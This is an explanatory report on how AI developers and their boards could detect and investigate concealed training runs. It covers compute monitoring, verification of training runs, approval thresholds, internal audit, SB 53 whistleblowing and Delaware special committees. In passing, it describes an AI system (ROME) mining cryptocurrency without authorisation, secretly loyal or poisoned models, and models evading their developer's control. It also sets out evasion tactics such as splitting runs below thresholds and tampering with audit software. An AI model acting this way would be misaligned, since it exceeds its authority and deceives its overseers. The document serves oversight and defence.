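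Monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world caught ROME's cryptocurrency mining, but it could miss a model that never leaves the developer's own storage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that monitors all such traffic. It would prevent the results of hidden work from being removed, but would not directly prevent the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests taps between servers that log random samples of the data passing through, which could show what a job was working on. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more, but the report describes this as very difficult.

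### Verifying what a training run did

An investigator who has the code, data and checkpoints from a run can check its description more directly. Shavit proposed an early plan for this in 2023. Chips would save snapshots of a model's weights at random times, and the developer would keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check whether the declared training could have produced the snapshots. If a snapshot matched no transcript, the developer would have to explain an undeclared run. Shavit identified several unsolved technical problems and did not claim the plan was ready to deploy.

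The plan works much better for large runs. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. If a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips for a month, about 950 of those 1,000 would hold a snapshot of it. Inspectors who picked 240 of the developer's chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that did. A 700 GPU-hour run would leave only about three snapshots across all 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to examine most of the chips for the same chance. Shavit says the framework does not cover small-scale training, although he recognises that fine-tuning a large model can cause substantial harm.

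Repeating a large run in full would take as much computing power as the original, and the result would probably not match exactly because of small numerical differences between chips. Later methods therefore check only parts of a run or look for evidence that takes less computation to check. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's weights, and allows for harmless numerical differences. It also notes that cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees but still require a lot of computation for large models.

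In *Training Witnesses* (2026), developers stream their training runs to a trusted website that runs lightweight checks on them. The site compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the training data with known collections of text and shows how much of the data matches. An investigator could use something similar to look for documents that someone had slipped into an approved run. But developers train on a lot of private data that no public collection contains, so a few hundred malicious documents might not stand out.

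Signed records can make later tampering easier to detect. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign claims about a run's data, code, software, settings, hardware, timing and output files, and tie the claims to the exact model that resulted. If someone later replaced the model or altered its record, the two would no longer match. The claims don't cover the run's purpose, and a signed entry could still be false, so an investigator would still have to read the code and examine the data to judge what the run was for.

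Small runs are cheap to repeat. An engineer with the original files could rerun an entire 700 GPU-hour job for about $2,100 and compare the resulting model with the one on record. Choosing which job to repeat is harder. If a developer ran 10,000 jobs of this size in a month and one had a false description, rerunning 100 at random would cost about $210,000 and have a 1 percent chance of including it. A colleague's tip that narrowed the search to one team or one week would greatly improve those odds.

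### Approval before large runs

A developer can also make concealment harder by requiring several people to approve a training run before it starts. For example, the researcher's manager could confirm the purpose, a safety reviewer could examine the data and planned tests, and someone from finance or security could confirm the amount of compute. The scheduler would refuse the job until all of them had approved it. A person who wanted to hide a run would then have to deceive the reviewers or recruit them. The approvals would also record the stated purpose in advance, which makes it harder to invent an innocent one afterwards.

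There is little public evidence on how such rules work at AI developers. The closest proposal is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on how companies use their own most advanced systems. It recommends written policies on who may use these systems and under what conditions, with a dedicated team and an oversight board to supervise decisions. The report mainly covers the use of finished models, but a company could apply the same structure to training them.

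The main objection to approvals is that they slow research. Researchers learn by trying many things quickly, and a competitor without the same rules may move faster. Waiting can also be expensive. If 10,000 chips sit idle for a day while a reviewer is away, the developer loses 240,000 GPU-hours, or $720,000 at $3 each. The developer can avoid much of this loss by running other jobs or by reviewing a large run while the team is still preparing it.

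How much the rules slow research depends largely on where the company sets the threshold. If the developer in the earlier example, with 72 million GPU-hours a month, required approval for runs above 10^23 FLOP, or about 69,000 GPU-hours, reviewers would face at most about 1,000 runs a month, and far fewer if several very large runs took most of the chips. With a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, the maximum would be about 100,000, and reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them. So the objection that approval slows research is weak for the largest runs but strong for small ones, which are also the runs that the totals miss.

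A threshold also gives people a reason to split their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer could train a model in stages through several providers or accounts to stay below a reporting limit. An employee could do the same with several small jobs, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint. The developer can prevent this by adding up all the compute that has gone into a model and its earlier versions.

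For small runs, logging everything and reviewing a sample afterwards may be more practical. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, recommends this as a minimum for internal use of powerful models, followed by systems that can intervene in real time, though it acknowledges that some companies may be reluctant. Developers could also log and sample fine-tuning jobs, requiring prior approval only for those that change a model due for release, since these can do the most harm for their size.

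Requiring several signatures offers little protection if all the signers depend on the same person. Two managers who report to the executive behind a run may both sign without asking questions. AI approvers pose a similar problem, because two copies of the same model may share a flaw or hidden loyalty. At least one approver should therefore be a person whose pay and job do not depend on whoever wants the run.

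## How does a suspicion reach the board?

Engineers, security staff and accountants keep the records that could expose a hidden training run, and directors rarely look at those records. Independent directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives. A suspicion therefore usually passes through several people before the board hears of it. Any of them may choose not to pass it on, either to protect someone or because it looks unimportant.

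| Route | Example | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's report | An engineer finds checkpoints that match no model in the company's inventory | The supervisor who hears it first, or whoever runs the reporting channel |
| Internal audit finding | Auditors cannot reconcile a month's GPU-hours | Executives who keep compute out of the audit plan, restrict access to logs or press auditors to soften the finding |
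| Security or finance alert | A chip draws full power while the scheduler lists it as idle | The analyst who closes the alert, or the head of security or finance, who normally answers to the chief executive |

Staff can easily keep an alert from reaching the board without meaning to. The researchers who trained ROME at first mistook the firewall's warnings for an ordinary security incident. Anthropic staff read only about one in 2,000 of the agent transcripts that monitors flag. Finance staff who notice an unexpectedly high cloud bill will probably ask the team responsible for it, and a plausible answer from the culprit may end their inquiry.

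A board could reduce this risk with a written rule about which discrepancies go straight to the chair of the audit committee. For example, a developer with 100,000 GPUs might report any month in which staff still cannot account for more than 360,000 GPU-hours (0.5 percent of the total) after two weeks. The rule would also need triggers that do not depend on size, such as a supposedly idle chip drawing full power, because small fine-tuning runs would never reach the threshold.

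### How employers usually discover fraud

Fraud investigators have much more data on ordinary workplace dishonesty than anyone has on misused compute. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analysed 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

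Tips uncovered 43 percent of the fraud cases, compared with 15 percent for internal audit and 13 percent for management reviews. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, so roughly a quarter of all the cases began with an employee's report. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor. After discovering a fraud, the organisation alerted management in 64 percent of cases and the board in only 25 percent, although many of the frauds were probably too small to concern directors, since the median loss was $104,000.

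Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees, and the median loss was more than nine times as large. This could be because senior people can block reports about themselves, or just because they have more ways to hide what they do.

These figures may not apply to AI developers. ACFE defines occupational fraud as misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. Mining cryptocurrency on the company's chips fits that definition, but secretly training a model to serve a political cause may not. The survey also covers only completed investigations in which the respondent was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

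The sources of tips would probably differ too. About a third of the tips in the survey came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and vendors. A chip supplier may notice a diverted order, as Nvidia's staff did in Tesla's case, but few outsiders could notice a training run on chips the developer owns, so the main witnesses would be employees.

### The case for internal auditors

Internal auditors can take a finding to the board without an executive's permission. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that this would help directors who otherwise depend on management for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit assesses how reliable that account is. For example, if the head of infrastructure reported that every GPU-hour had an explanation, auditors could check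 whether staff had actually measured idle time.

Schuett also proposes that auditors look for weaknesses in a developer's safety tests and check whether the company follows its own safety policies. Whistleblowers could contact them too, though he acknowledges that this is not a typical part of an auditor's job. An employee might find it easier to trust an auditor than a manager, and sensitive information would stay inside the company.

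He admits three limits:

- **Friction:** Audits take up researchers' time, and a serious finding could delay a model's release by weeks or months. Schuett replies that a delay can be in the developer's own interest. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
- **Capture by management:** Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside reviewers to complement them.
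- **Dependence on able individuals:** Few people know both AI and auditing. Developers would have to train auditors in AI, train AI governance specialists in auditing, or do some of each.

Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these limits. In cases of concealed compute use, capture is probably the most serious limit, because a suspected executive may have a say in the auditors' budget or careers. Friction matters less, since auditors can compare usage records without delaying a release.

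### Which developers have internal audit?

It is unclear which leading developers have an internal audit function. Schuett, relying on public information up to 2024, wrote that none seemed to have one, but that companies might keep such a team private or call it something else. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) do not identify one either in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They report that developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but they see little evidence of independent checks on governance across a whole company.

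Anthropic comes somewhat closer. It had METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, review an internal report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But an outside review of one report still falls short of a standing team that can choose what to examine and take its findings to the board.

Developers now have more reason to create internal audit teams. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risks, and to having the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide who does the checking. Gomez and colleagues also describe internal audit as standard at publicly listed firms, so investors may expect it of any developer that goes public.

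### What to audit, who should do it and how often

The design study by Gomez and colleagues distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's governance. A check on compute would mainly be a systems audit, which also covers access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Systems audits can use established IT and cybersecurity methods, they need fewer AI specialists than model audits, and their findings stay current for longer.

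Governance audits, which examine who makes decisions and who oversees them, are the cheapest but can miss technical failures. The study gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented incident-response procedures but had not patched known vulnerabilities when hackers breached it in 2017. Similarly, an AI developer could have a sound policy requiring three approvals for a large training run, but a scheduler that starts the run without them.

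The company must also decide whether to employ the auditors itself. In-house auditors know its systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but the public may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company and needs more access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive on staff who can bring in outside specialists.

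Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. That may not be often enough for an AI developer, whose models and organisation can change greatly within months. Auditors who tested the records of one randomly chosen month a year would have a one in twelve chance of covering a secret run that fell within a single month. The study suggests auditing the riskiest areas more often, particularly after serious incidents, and conducting rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem arises.

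In continuous auditing, software checks records automatically as they come in. This seems well suited to compute, because software could compare the scheduler's entries with power readings every hour. But it is expensive to set up, and someone has to audit the software too, because an insider who could change its settings might make it ignore a particular group of chips.

### Reporting channels under California's SB 53

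The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires some developers to give employees a reporting channel that leads to the board. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. At the rate used earlier, that takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or nearly a month's capacity at a developer with 100,000 GPUs. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must provide the channel.

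*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. The list is probably longer now, since developers have continued to train larger models.

According to the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the channel must let "covered employees" report anonymously. The company must give whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

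Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. LawAI says the definition might cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

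An employee can use the channel to report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

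This definition could leave out some of the most worrying uses of a hidden model. LawAI points out that it does not cover a cyberattack or other crime that a person directs a model to commit. It might therefore cover a model that hacked a rival on its own initiative, but not an executive who ordered a secretly loyal model to do so. The definition is broader in another respect, because the law's whistleblower protections, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refer to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A hidden model could therefore qualify even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

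If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company no longer has to share the report with the accused. However, this provision does not expressly forbid sharing it or specify who should handle the complaint instead. If the chief executive is the suspect and the legal department runs the reporting channel, he may learn of the complaint from his own staff. A board could prevent this by having such complaints go directly to an independent director.

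### An engineer finds an unexplained run

Suppose an engineer who maintains a large AI developer's storage systems finds checkpoints from a job that has reserved 1,000 chips. The scheduler lists the job as routine testing, but testing a finished model does not normally produce checkpoints. These checkpoints also match nothing in the company's inventory. The engineer does not know what the model can do or who wanted it.

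She may count as a covered employee if her work includes protecting model weights from theft. But to use the channel, she must believe in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. If all she can honestly report is that she cannot explain the computing job, she probably does not meet that test.

The engineer may find it easier to argue that the developer violated SB 53 than that there is a danger. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must address catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally. If the framework requires safety tests that nobody ran on this model, the engineer may have grounds for a report. A newly trained model might be too small for the framework to cover, but a secretly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would still count as a frontier model, because SB 53 counts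 the compute used for the original training as well as any later fine-tuning.

The engineer also risks losing her job. The law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her report reveals a qualifying danger or violation, which is a stricter test than good faith. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section of the law if the employer identified and punished them. Even if she reports anonymously, her employer might soon identify her if only a few people can see the storage logs.

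California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Evidence that someone was using the chips for a private business, which could be theft, would help her case, but a false label alone might not be enough. If she had a valid claim under SB 53 and showed that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which would pay for little more than three hours on those 1,000 chips at $3 per GPU-hour. A lawsuit for damages could cost the company much more.

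Even a successful report might reach directors too late. If the engineer made it just after a quarterly update, directors might not hear of it for three months. By then, a thirty-day run that was just starting when the engineer reported it would have been over for two months.

The law already requires listed companies to have a channel for complaints about accounting, which might accept a report of false compute records. A board could go further by letting anyone, including contractors, report compute use that they cannot explain, and by requiring that an independent director be told within days. People making reports would then not have to judge whether a model was dangerous. Such a channel would attract false alarms, so the director would need an engineer from outside the team being reported to check each report.

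## How is a special committee set up, and what can it demand?

When a director learns of something like the engineer's unexplained checkpoints, the board must decide whether to investigate and who should do it. If executives may be involved, the board can appoint a special committee of independent directors to investigate. The committee's powers depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in company disputes and has ruled on such committees for decades.

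### The duty to respond to warning signs

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty to oversee it, which courts trace to a 1996 ruling about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors can breach this duty by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or by knowingly ignoring warnings. The engineer's report could be such a warning.

Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the company's directors, alleging that no system required anyone to tell the board about food safety. Managers chose whether to include it in their general reports, as JD Supra explains. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it because food safety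 was "mission critical" to the company and directors must make a good faith effort to monitor such risks.

No court appears to have decided whether compute records are as central to an AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. A shareholder would probably have a stronger case over an untested model than over wasted computing power, because *Marchand* concerned compliance with safety rules and California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

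Oversight claims are hard to win. Courts have called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains that a plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Courts have traditionally required an "utter failure" to attempt a reasonable reporting system, according to Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019). In *Marchand*, the court decided only that the suit could continue.

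Directors who lose could still have to pay damages themselves. A company's charter can protect them from damages for carelessness, but Gibson Dunn (2019) notes that failing to make the effort is a breach of loyalty, which that protection does not cover.

Directors who investigate honestly but reach the wrong answer therefore face little risk under this doctrine. Directors who read the engineer's report and do nothing face more. A board that receives such a report does not have to form a special committee at once, and asking an outside engineer to examine the checkpoints might be enough for the first few days.

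### Fact-finding committees and special litigation committees

A fact-finding committee establishes what happened and what the company should do about it. A special litigation committee has a narrower job and usually starts work after a shareholder files a derivative suit against directors or executives. The claim in such a suit belongs to the company, so the committee can investigate whether the company should pursue it, settle it or ask the court to dismiss it.

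| | Fact-finding committee | Special litigation committee |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A suspicion inside the company | A shareholder's derivative suit |
| Main question | What happened? | Is the suit in the company's interest? |
| Court review | None unless someone later sues | Before the court ends the suit |
| Burden of proving independence | None at the start | On the committee |

In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court set the test for a special committee's request to end a suit. McCormick (2026), the head of the Court of Chancery, described the test's two steps in *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al*. First, the committee must show that its members were independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for their conclusions. If a material fact on any of these points remains in dispute, the judge must refuse the request.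 Second, if the committee succeeds, the judge can still use her own business judgement to decide whether the suit should end.

A shareholder can also question the committee under oath. In the same case, which concerned share sales at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, McCormick ordered the committee to disclose transcripts of interviews with one of its members and its lead lawyer. She rejected the argument that publicity would make witnesses less open, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Told to Disclose Depositions From Insider Trading Case* (2026).

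These rules are specific to Delaware. Baker Botts' *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences* notes that companies incorporated in Texas, as Tesla now is, have different procedures.

A board investigating a hidden training run would normally start with a fact-finding committee. Because a shareholder may sue later and the company may want to rely on the committee's findings, the board should from the outset choose members who could pass the *Zapata* test.

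### The board resolution

Under section 141(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (*§ 141. Board of directors*), a committee needs only one member. It can exercise all the board's powers over the company's business, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that require a shareholder vote, such as a merger.

The words "to the extent" make the drafting important. A committee authorized only to "review and report" may be unable to suspend anyone or stop a computing job, even though the board could have given it both powers.

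A few directors can be enough to create a special committee. Unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise, a majority of directors is enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of nine, five directors could meet and three of them could create the committee. The board can also act without a meeting if every director consents. A chief executive who sits on the board could block this by declining to sign, so the independent directors should plan to hold a meeting.

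### Choosing independent members

*In re Oracle* (2003) is the best-known warning about choosing committee members. Several directors of the software company Oracle had sold shares shortly before it announced disappointing results, and shareholders accused them of insider trading. A special litigation committee of two Stanford professors found no wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit.

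One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members as a doctoral student. Another had given Stanford $15.8 million, personally and through his foundation. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, had discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme there. Both committee members had tenure, so none of the three could realistically threaten their jobs.

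The judge, Strine, still refused to end the suit. He put the burden on the committee to remove any material doubt about its independence. He accepted that the professors had nothing to lose financially but wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus". People also care about colleagues, benefactors and their standing in an institution.

McCormick applied this reasoning to Coinbase in January 2026. The company's two-member committee had spent ten months reviewing about 60,000 documents and interviewing 21 witnesses. In a 332-page report, it concluded that the claims against the directors lacked merit. But one member, Gokul Rajaram, had invested at least 50 times since 2019 alongside the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, one of the accused. Andreessen had also backed Rajaram's start-up, which Facebook later bought while Andreessen was on its board.

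Rajaram testified that the joint investments might be worth $2 million to $4 million, at most 1 percent of his net worth, which the committee put at about $400 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Coinbase Directors Face Insider Suit for Now* reports that McCormick did not question his good faith but found that his ties created an unacceptable risk of bias. The suit continued because one compromised member of a two-person committee is enough to defeat a motion to end it.

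AI developers could easily have this problem, since their directors often come from the same circle of investors and founders. Candidates can still pass the test, however. McCormick wrote that fear of social awkwardness does not by itself disqualify anyone, and that a prominent figure in Silicon Valley does not compromise everyone who lives there. Before appointing candidates, a board should ask them about past jobs, joint investments, donations and friendships. It should ask the committee's advisers the same questions, because they must meet the same standard under the ruling.

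### The 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for listed companies to establish that a director is independent. If the board has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts must now presume under section 144 of the state's corporation law that the director has no disqualifying interest in a transaction they are not a party to. To rebut this, a challenger must present "substantial and particularized facts". Directors of private companies do not get this presumption.

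The first court to apply the presumption read it broadly. *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026) concerned a $50 million share grant to a company's founder and chairman, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). The judge also used the presumption to decide whether the board could fairly consider suing its own members, according to Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues' *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (2026). The directors' shared board seats, investments and business ties with the founder were not material enough to overcome the presumption. Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm advised the Coinbase committee, call the ruling "welcome comfort" for directors.

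Those ties sound much like Rajaram's, but the Coinbase suit began in 2023, too early for the new rules to apply. The plaintiff in *Ayers* had to disprove the directors' independence, whereas a special litigation committee has to prove its own. No court appears to have decided whether the presumption changes the committee's burden. Until one does, a board would be unwise to rely on stock exchange criteria alone.

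The amendments also created safe harbours, which protect some transactions with insiders from legal challenge. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). One protects a deal with a controlling shareholder if a suitable committee approves it. The committee's decision can stand even if a court later finds that one member was not independent, provided a majority of the independent members approved the deal. This rule is more lenient than the one that defeated Coinbase's committee, but it applies to approving deals, not to ending lawsuits.

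Safe-harbour protection is not automatic. In August 2026, in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the Court of Chancery refused to apply a safe harbour at an early stage of the case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) explains that the court still dismissed the claims against most of the directors because of protections in the company's charter. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) notes that courts have only begun to interpret amended Section 144.

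When someone conceals their use of a developer's computing power, the disclosure requirement may matter most. Suppose a chief executive secretly lets his other company use the developer's chips. He cannot claim that the directors approved the arrangement if they did not know the material facts. Unless shareholders approved it in an informed vote, he would have to show that it was fair to the developer.

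### Advisers, evidence and access

A committee needs authority to hire its own lawyers, accountants and engineers, and to have the company pay them without approval from the executives under suspicion. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's advice, if they chose the expert with reasonable care and reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. Directors might be protected in relying on an accountant's assurance about GPU-hours, but probably not on the accountant's opinion of a model's behaviour. The section also protects good faith reliance on company records, although directors who suspect that the records are false would struggle to claim that protection.

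The committee's budget should include its own compute, because otherwise the committee would have to request it from the people who allocate chips, and they may be the suspects. At the rates used earlier, 50,000 GPU-hours would cost $150,000 and let the committee's engineers repeat about 70 small fine-tuning jobs.

The committee's first task is to preserve evidence. It can order staff to stop automatic deletion of scheduler logs, power readings, messages, training data and checkpoints. A general notice would also warn the culprit, so a trusted administrator should first copy the most fragile records to storage that the suspects cannot alter. A thousand checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model would take up 140 terabytes, which would cost $2,800 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte.

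If managers refuse access, any director can use their separate right to inspect records under Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code. This right covers the company's books and "other corporate records", as long as the purpose is reasonably related to the director's position. The Court of Chancery can order the company to comply, and if the company claims the director's purpose is improper, it must prove it. The section does not mention scheduler logs, but a director would have a good argument that it covers them.

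Shareholders have a much narrower right. They can generally see formal documents such as board minutes, materials given to directors and annual accounts. To get other specific records, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. A director would therefore find it far easier than a shareholder to obtain the engineer's logs.

A suspect who sits on the board may also invoke section 220(d). The company could argue that he wants to interfere with the inquiry, and the court can limit what he sees. The committee should keep its working files separate from ordinary board papers so that he does not receive them by default.

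Besides letting the committee inspect records, the resolution should instruct employees to answer its questions, give the committee's engineers access to systems, and allow staff to speak to them without telling a manager. An employer can usually discipline someone who refuses to cooperate, but employees may still lie or forget.

### Stopping the harm before the inquiry ends

The Coinbase investigation took ten months, which would be far too long to leave a suspicious model in use. A committee may need to suspend someone's access, withdraw an AI agent's credentials or delay a product release before it knows who was responsible. These measures should be easy to reverse, because the suspect may be innocent.

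If the job is still running, the committee must choose whether to stop it or watch it. Watching might reveal who collects the results, but it lets a possibly dangerous model train for longer. It is also expensive, since a thousand chips cost about $72,000 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. Engineers could save a checkpoint and then pause the job, which preserves the model but probably alerts the job's owner. If the model might already be able to cause serious harm, pausing is the safer choice.

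### What a committee cannot compel

The most important power a committee lacks is subpoena power, the legal authority to make people testify or hand over documents. Section 141 lets the committee use the board's powers, but the board cannot issue subpoenas either. The committee can instruct current employees to cooperate, but it can only ask former employees unless they signed an agreement to do so. This matters when important witnesses have left. Jan Leike, for example, had already resigned from OpenAI when he complained publicly about his team's lack of compute.

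Suppliers can also refuse a committee's requests. A Tesla committee investigating the diverted chips could have examined Tesla's own orders, but it could not have forced Nvidia to release its employees' emails. A cloud contract may entitle a developer to usage records, so a board should check the company's contracts early. For records the contracts don't cover, the company could sue and ask a court to order disclosure, or refer the matter to prosecutors. Both take time, and prosecutors would pursue their own questions.

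The committee also cannot search an employee's home or seize a personal phone. If someone copied a model onto a private drive, the committee might learn from the company's logs that the copy exists, but not where it is now.

### Findings and decisions

The committee should put its findings in writing and separate what it has established from what it suspects. The board should also specify in the resolution who will act on them. It can let the committee decide what to do, including whether to dismiss an executive, or it can ask for a recommendation and make the decision itself.

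If the full board makes the final decision, the suspect's allies may vote on it. Giving the committee the final say avoids this, but then two or three directors would make a decision that could change the whole company. A reasonable compromise is to let the committee order temporary measures and leave dismissals and permanent changes to all the directors who are not implicated.

A later board majority can normally dissolve a special committee or narrow its mandate, unless the charter or bylaws require more votes. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, so a founder with voting control has a way to end the inquiry.

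### A mandate for a suspected hidden training run

In plain words, a resolution for the engineer's case could read as follows:

1. The committee will find out whether anyone has used the company's compute to train, alter or copy a model without approval, or under a false or missing description. "Anyone" includes directors, executives, contractors and AI systems.
2. It will also find out whether anyone has secretly changed the data, code or weights in an approved training run.
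3. It will locate every model that resulted, establish what each can do and whom it serves, and identify any product that contains it.
4. It will establish who knew, whether anyone blocked a warning, and whether the company gave false information to directors, investors or regulators.
5. It may see all records, systems and models, and question any employee in private. It will not rely on the company's own AI models to judge the evidence.
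6. It may hire its own advisers, spend up to a stated sum and use a stated number of GPU-hours. Management may not delay payment.
7. It may preserve evidence, suspend access, pause computing jobs and hold back releases.
8. It may follow evidence into other runs and earlier periods. It will tell the uninvolved directors when it does so but does not need their permission.
9. It will report to those directors within two weeks on any immediate danger, and then every month until it delivers written findings.

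Such a broad mandate could keep investigators busy for years and expose the private messages of staff who did nothing wrong. The early deadline helps because the committee must look for dangerous models before it reconstructs everyone's conduct. The committee can also limit message searches to people whose accounts or approvals appear in the relevant logs.

A narrower mandate, such as "whether any employee caused financial loss through unauthorised use of compute", would be cheaper. The table compares it with the broader one.

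| Suspected act | "Financial loss" mandate | Broader mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency on 1,000 chips for thirty days | Covers a loss of about $2.2 million | Covers it |
| Secretly training a model on the same chips | Covers the cost but not what the model does | Covers both |
| Fine-tuning a model for $2,100 and logging it as a test | Probably too small to pursue | Covers it |
| Slipping 250 malicious documents into an approved run | Misses it | Covers it under item 2 |

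In the last case, accountants could reconcile every GPU-hour, find no loss and answer the board's question correctly. The company could then announce that an independent committee had found no misuse of compute, and release the tampered model.

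## What do outside lawyers, accountants and engineers each do?

A special committee of two or three directors cannot read thousands of log entries or question dozens of employees by itself, so it hires specialists. Outside counsel normally leads the inquiry, interviews witnesses and advises the committee on the law. Forensic accountants trace who spent what and who approved it. Engineers find out whether the technical records are accurate and what any hidden model can do. The three groups depend on one another, because a lawyer may not know what a checkpoint is, and an engineer who confronts a suspect too early may alert that person before anyone has secured the evidence.

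### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege means that lawyers and their clients cannot be forced to disclose their confidential communications. The leading U.S. case on how it applies to companies is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. The company's top lawyer sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed 86 current and former employees. The tax authority then demanded the questionnaire answers and the interview notes.

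A lower court had limited attorney-client privilege to senior people who would act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior staff often have the information a lawyer needs. A storage engineer's statements to a developer's lawyers can therefore be as privileged as the chief executive's. The court did not decide whether the privilege also covers former employees, which could matter if a witness has left for a rival.

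The privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. An opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand to know what the engineer told counsel, but can ask her under oath what she saw in the storage system. Scheduler logs do not become privileged when the company hands them to a lawyer. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes how some litigants read too much into this distinction, including a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. In *Upjohn*, the justices gave a lawyer's interview notes especially strong protection because such notes reveal the lawyer's thinking.

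Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, in this case the committee or the company, so lawyers begin interviews with an Upjohn warning. They tell the employee that they do not represent her and that their client may later share what she says, even with prosecutors. The warning is fair to the employee, but it may lead a nervous witness to say less.

### When accountants and engineers share the privilege

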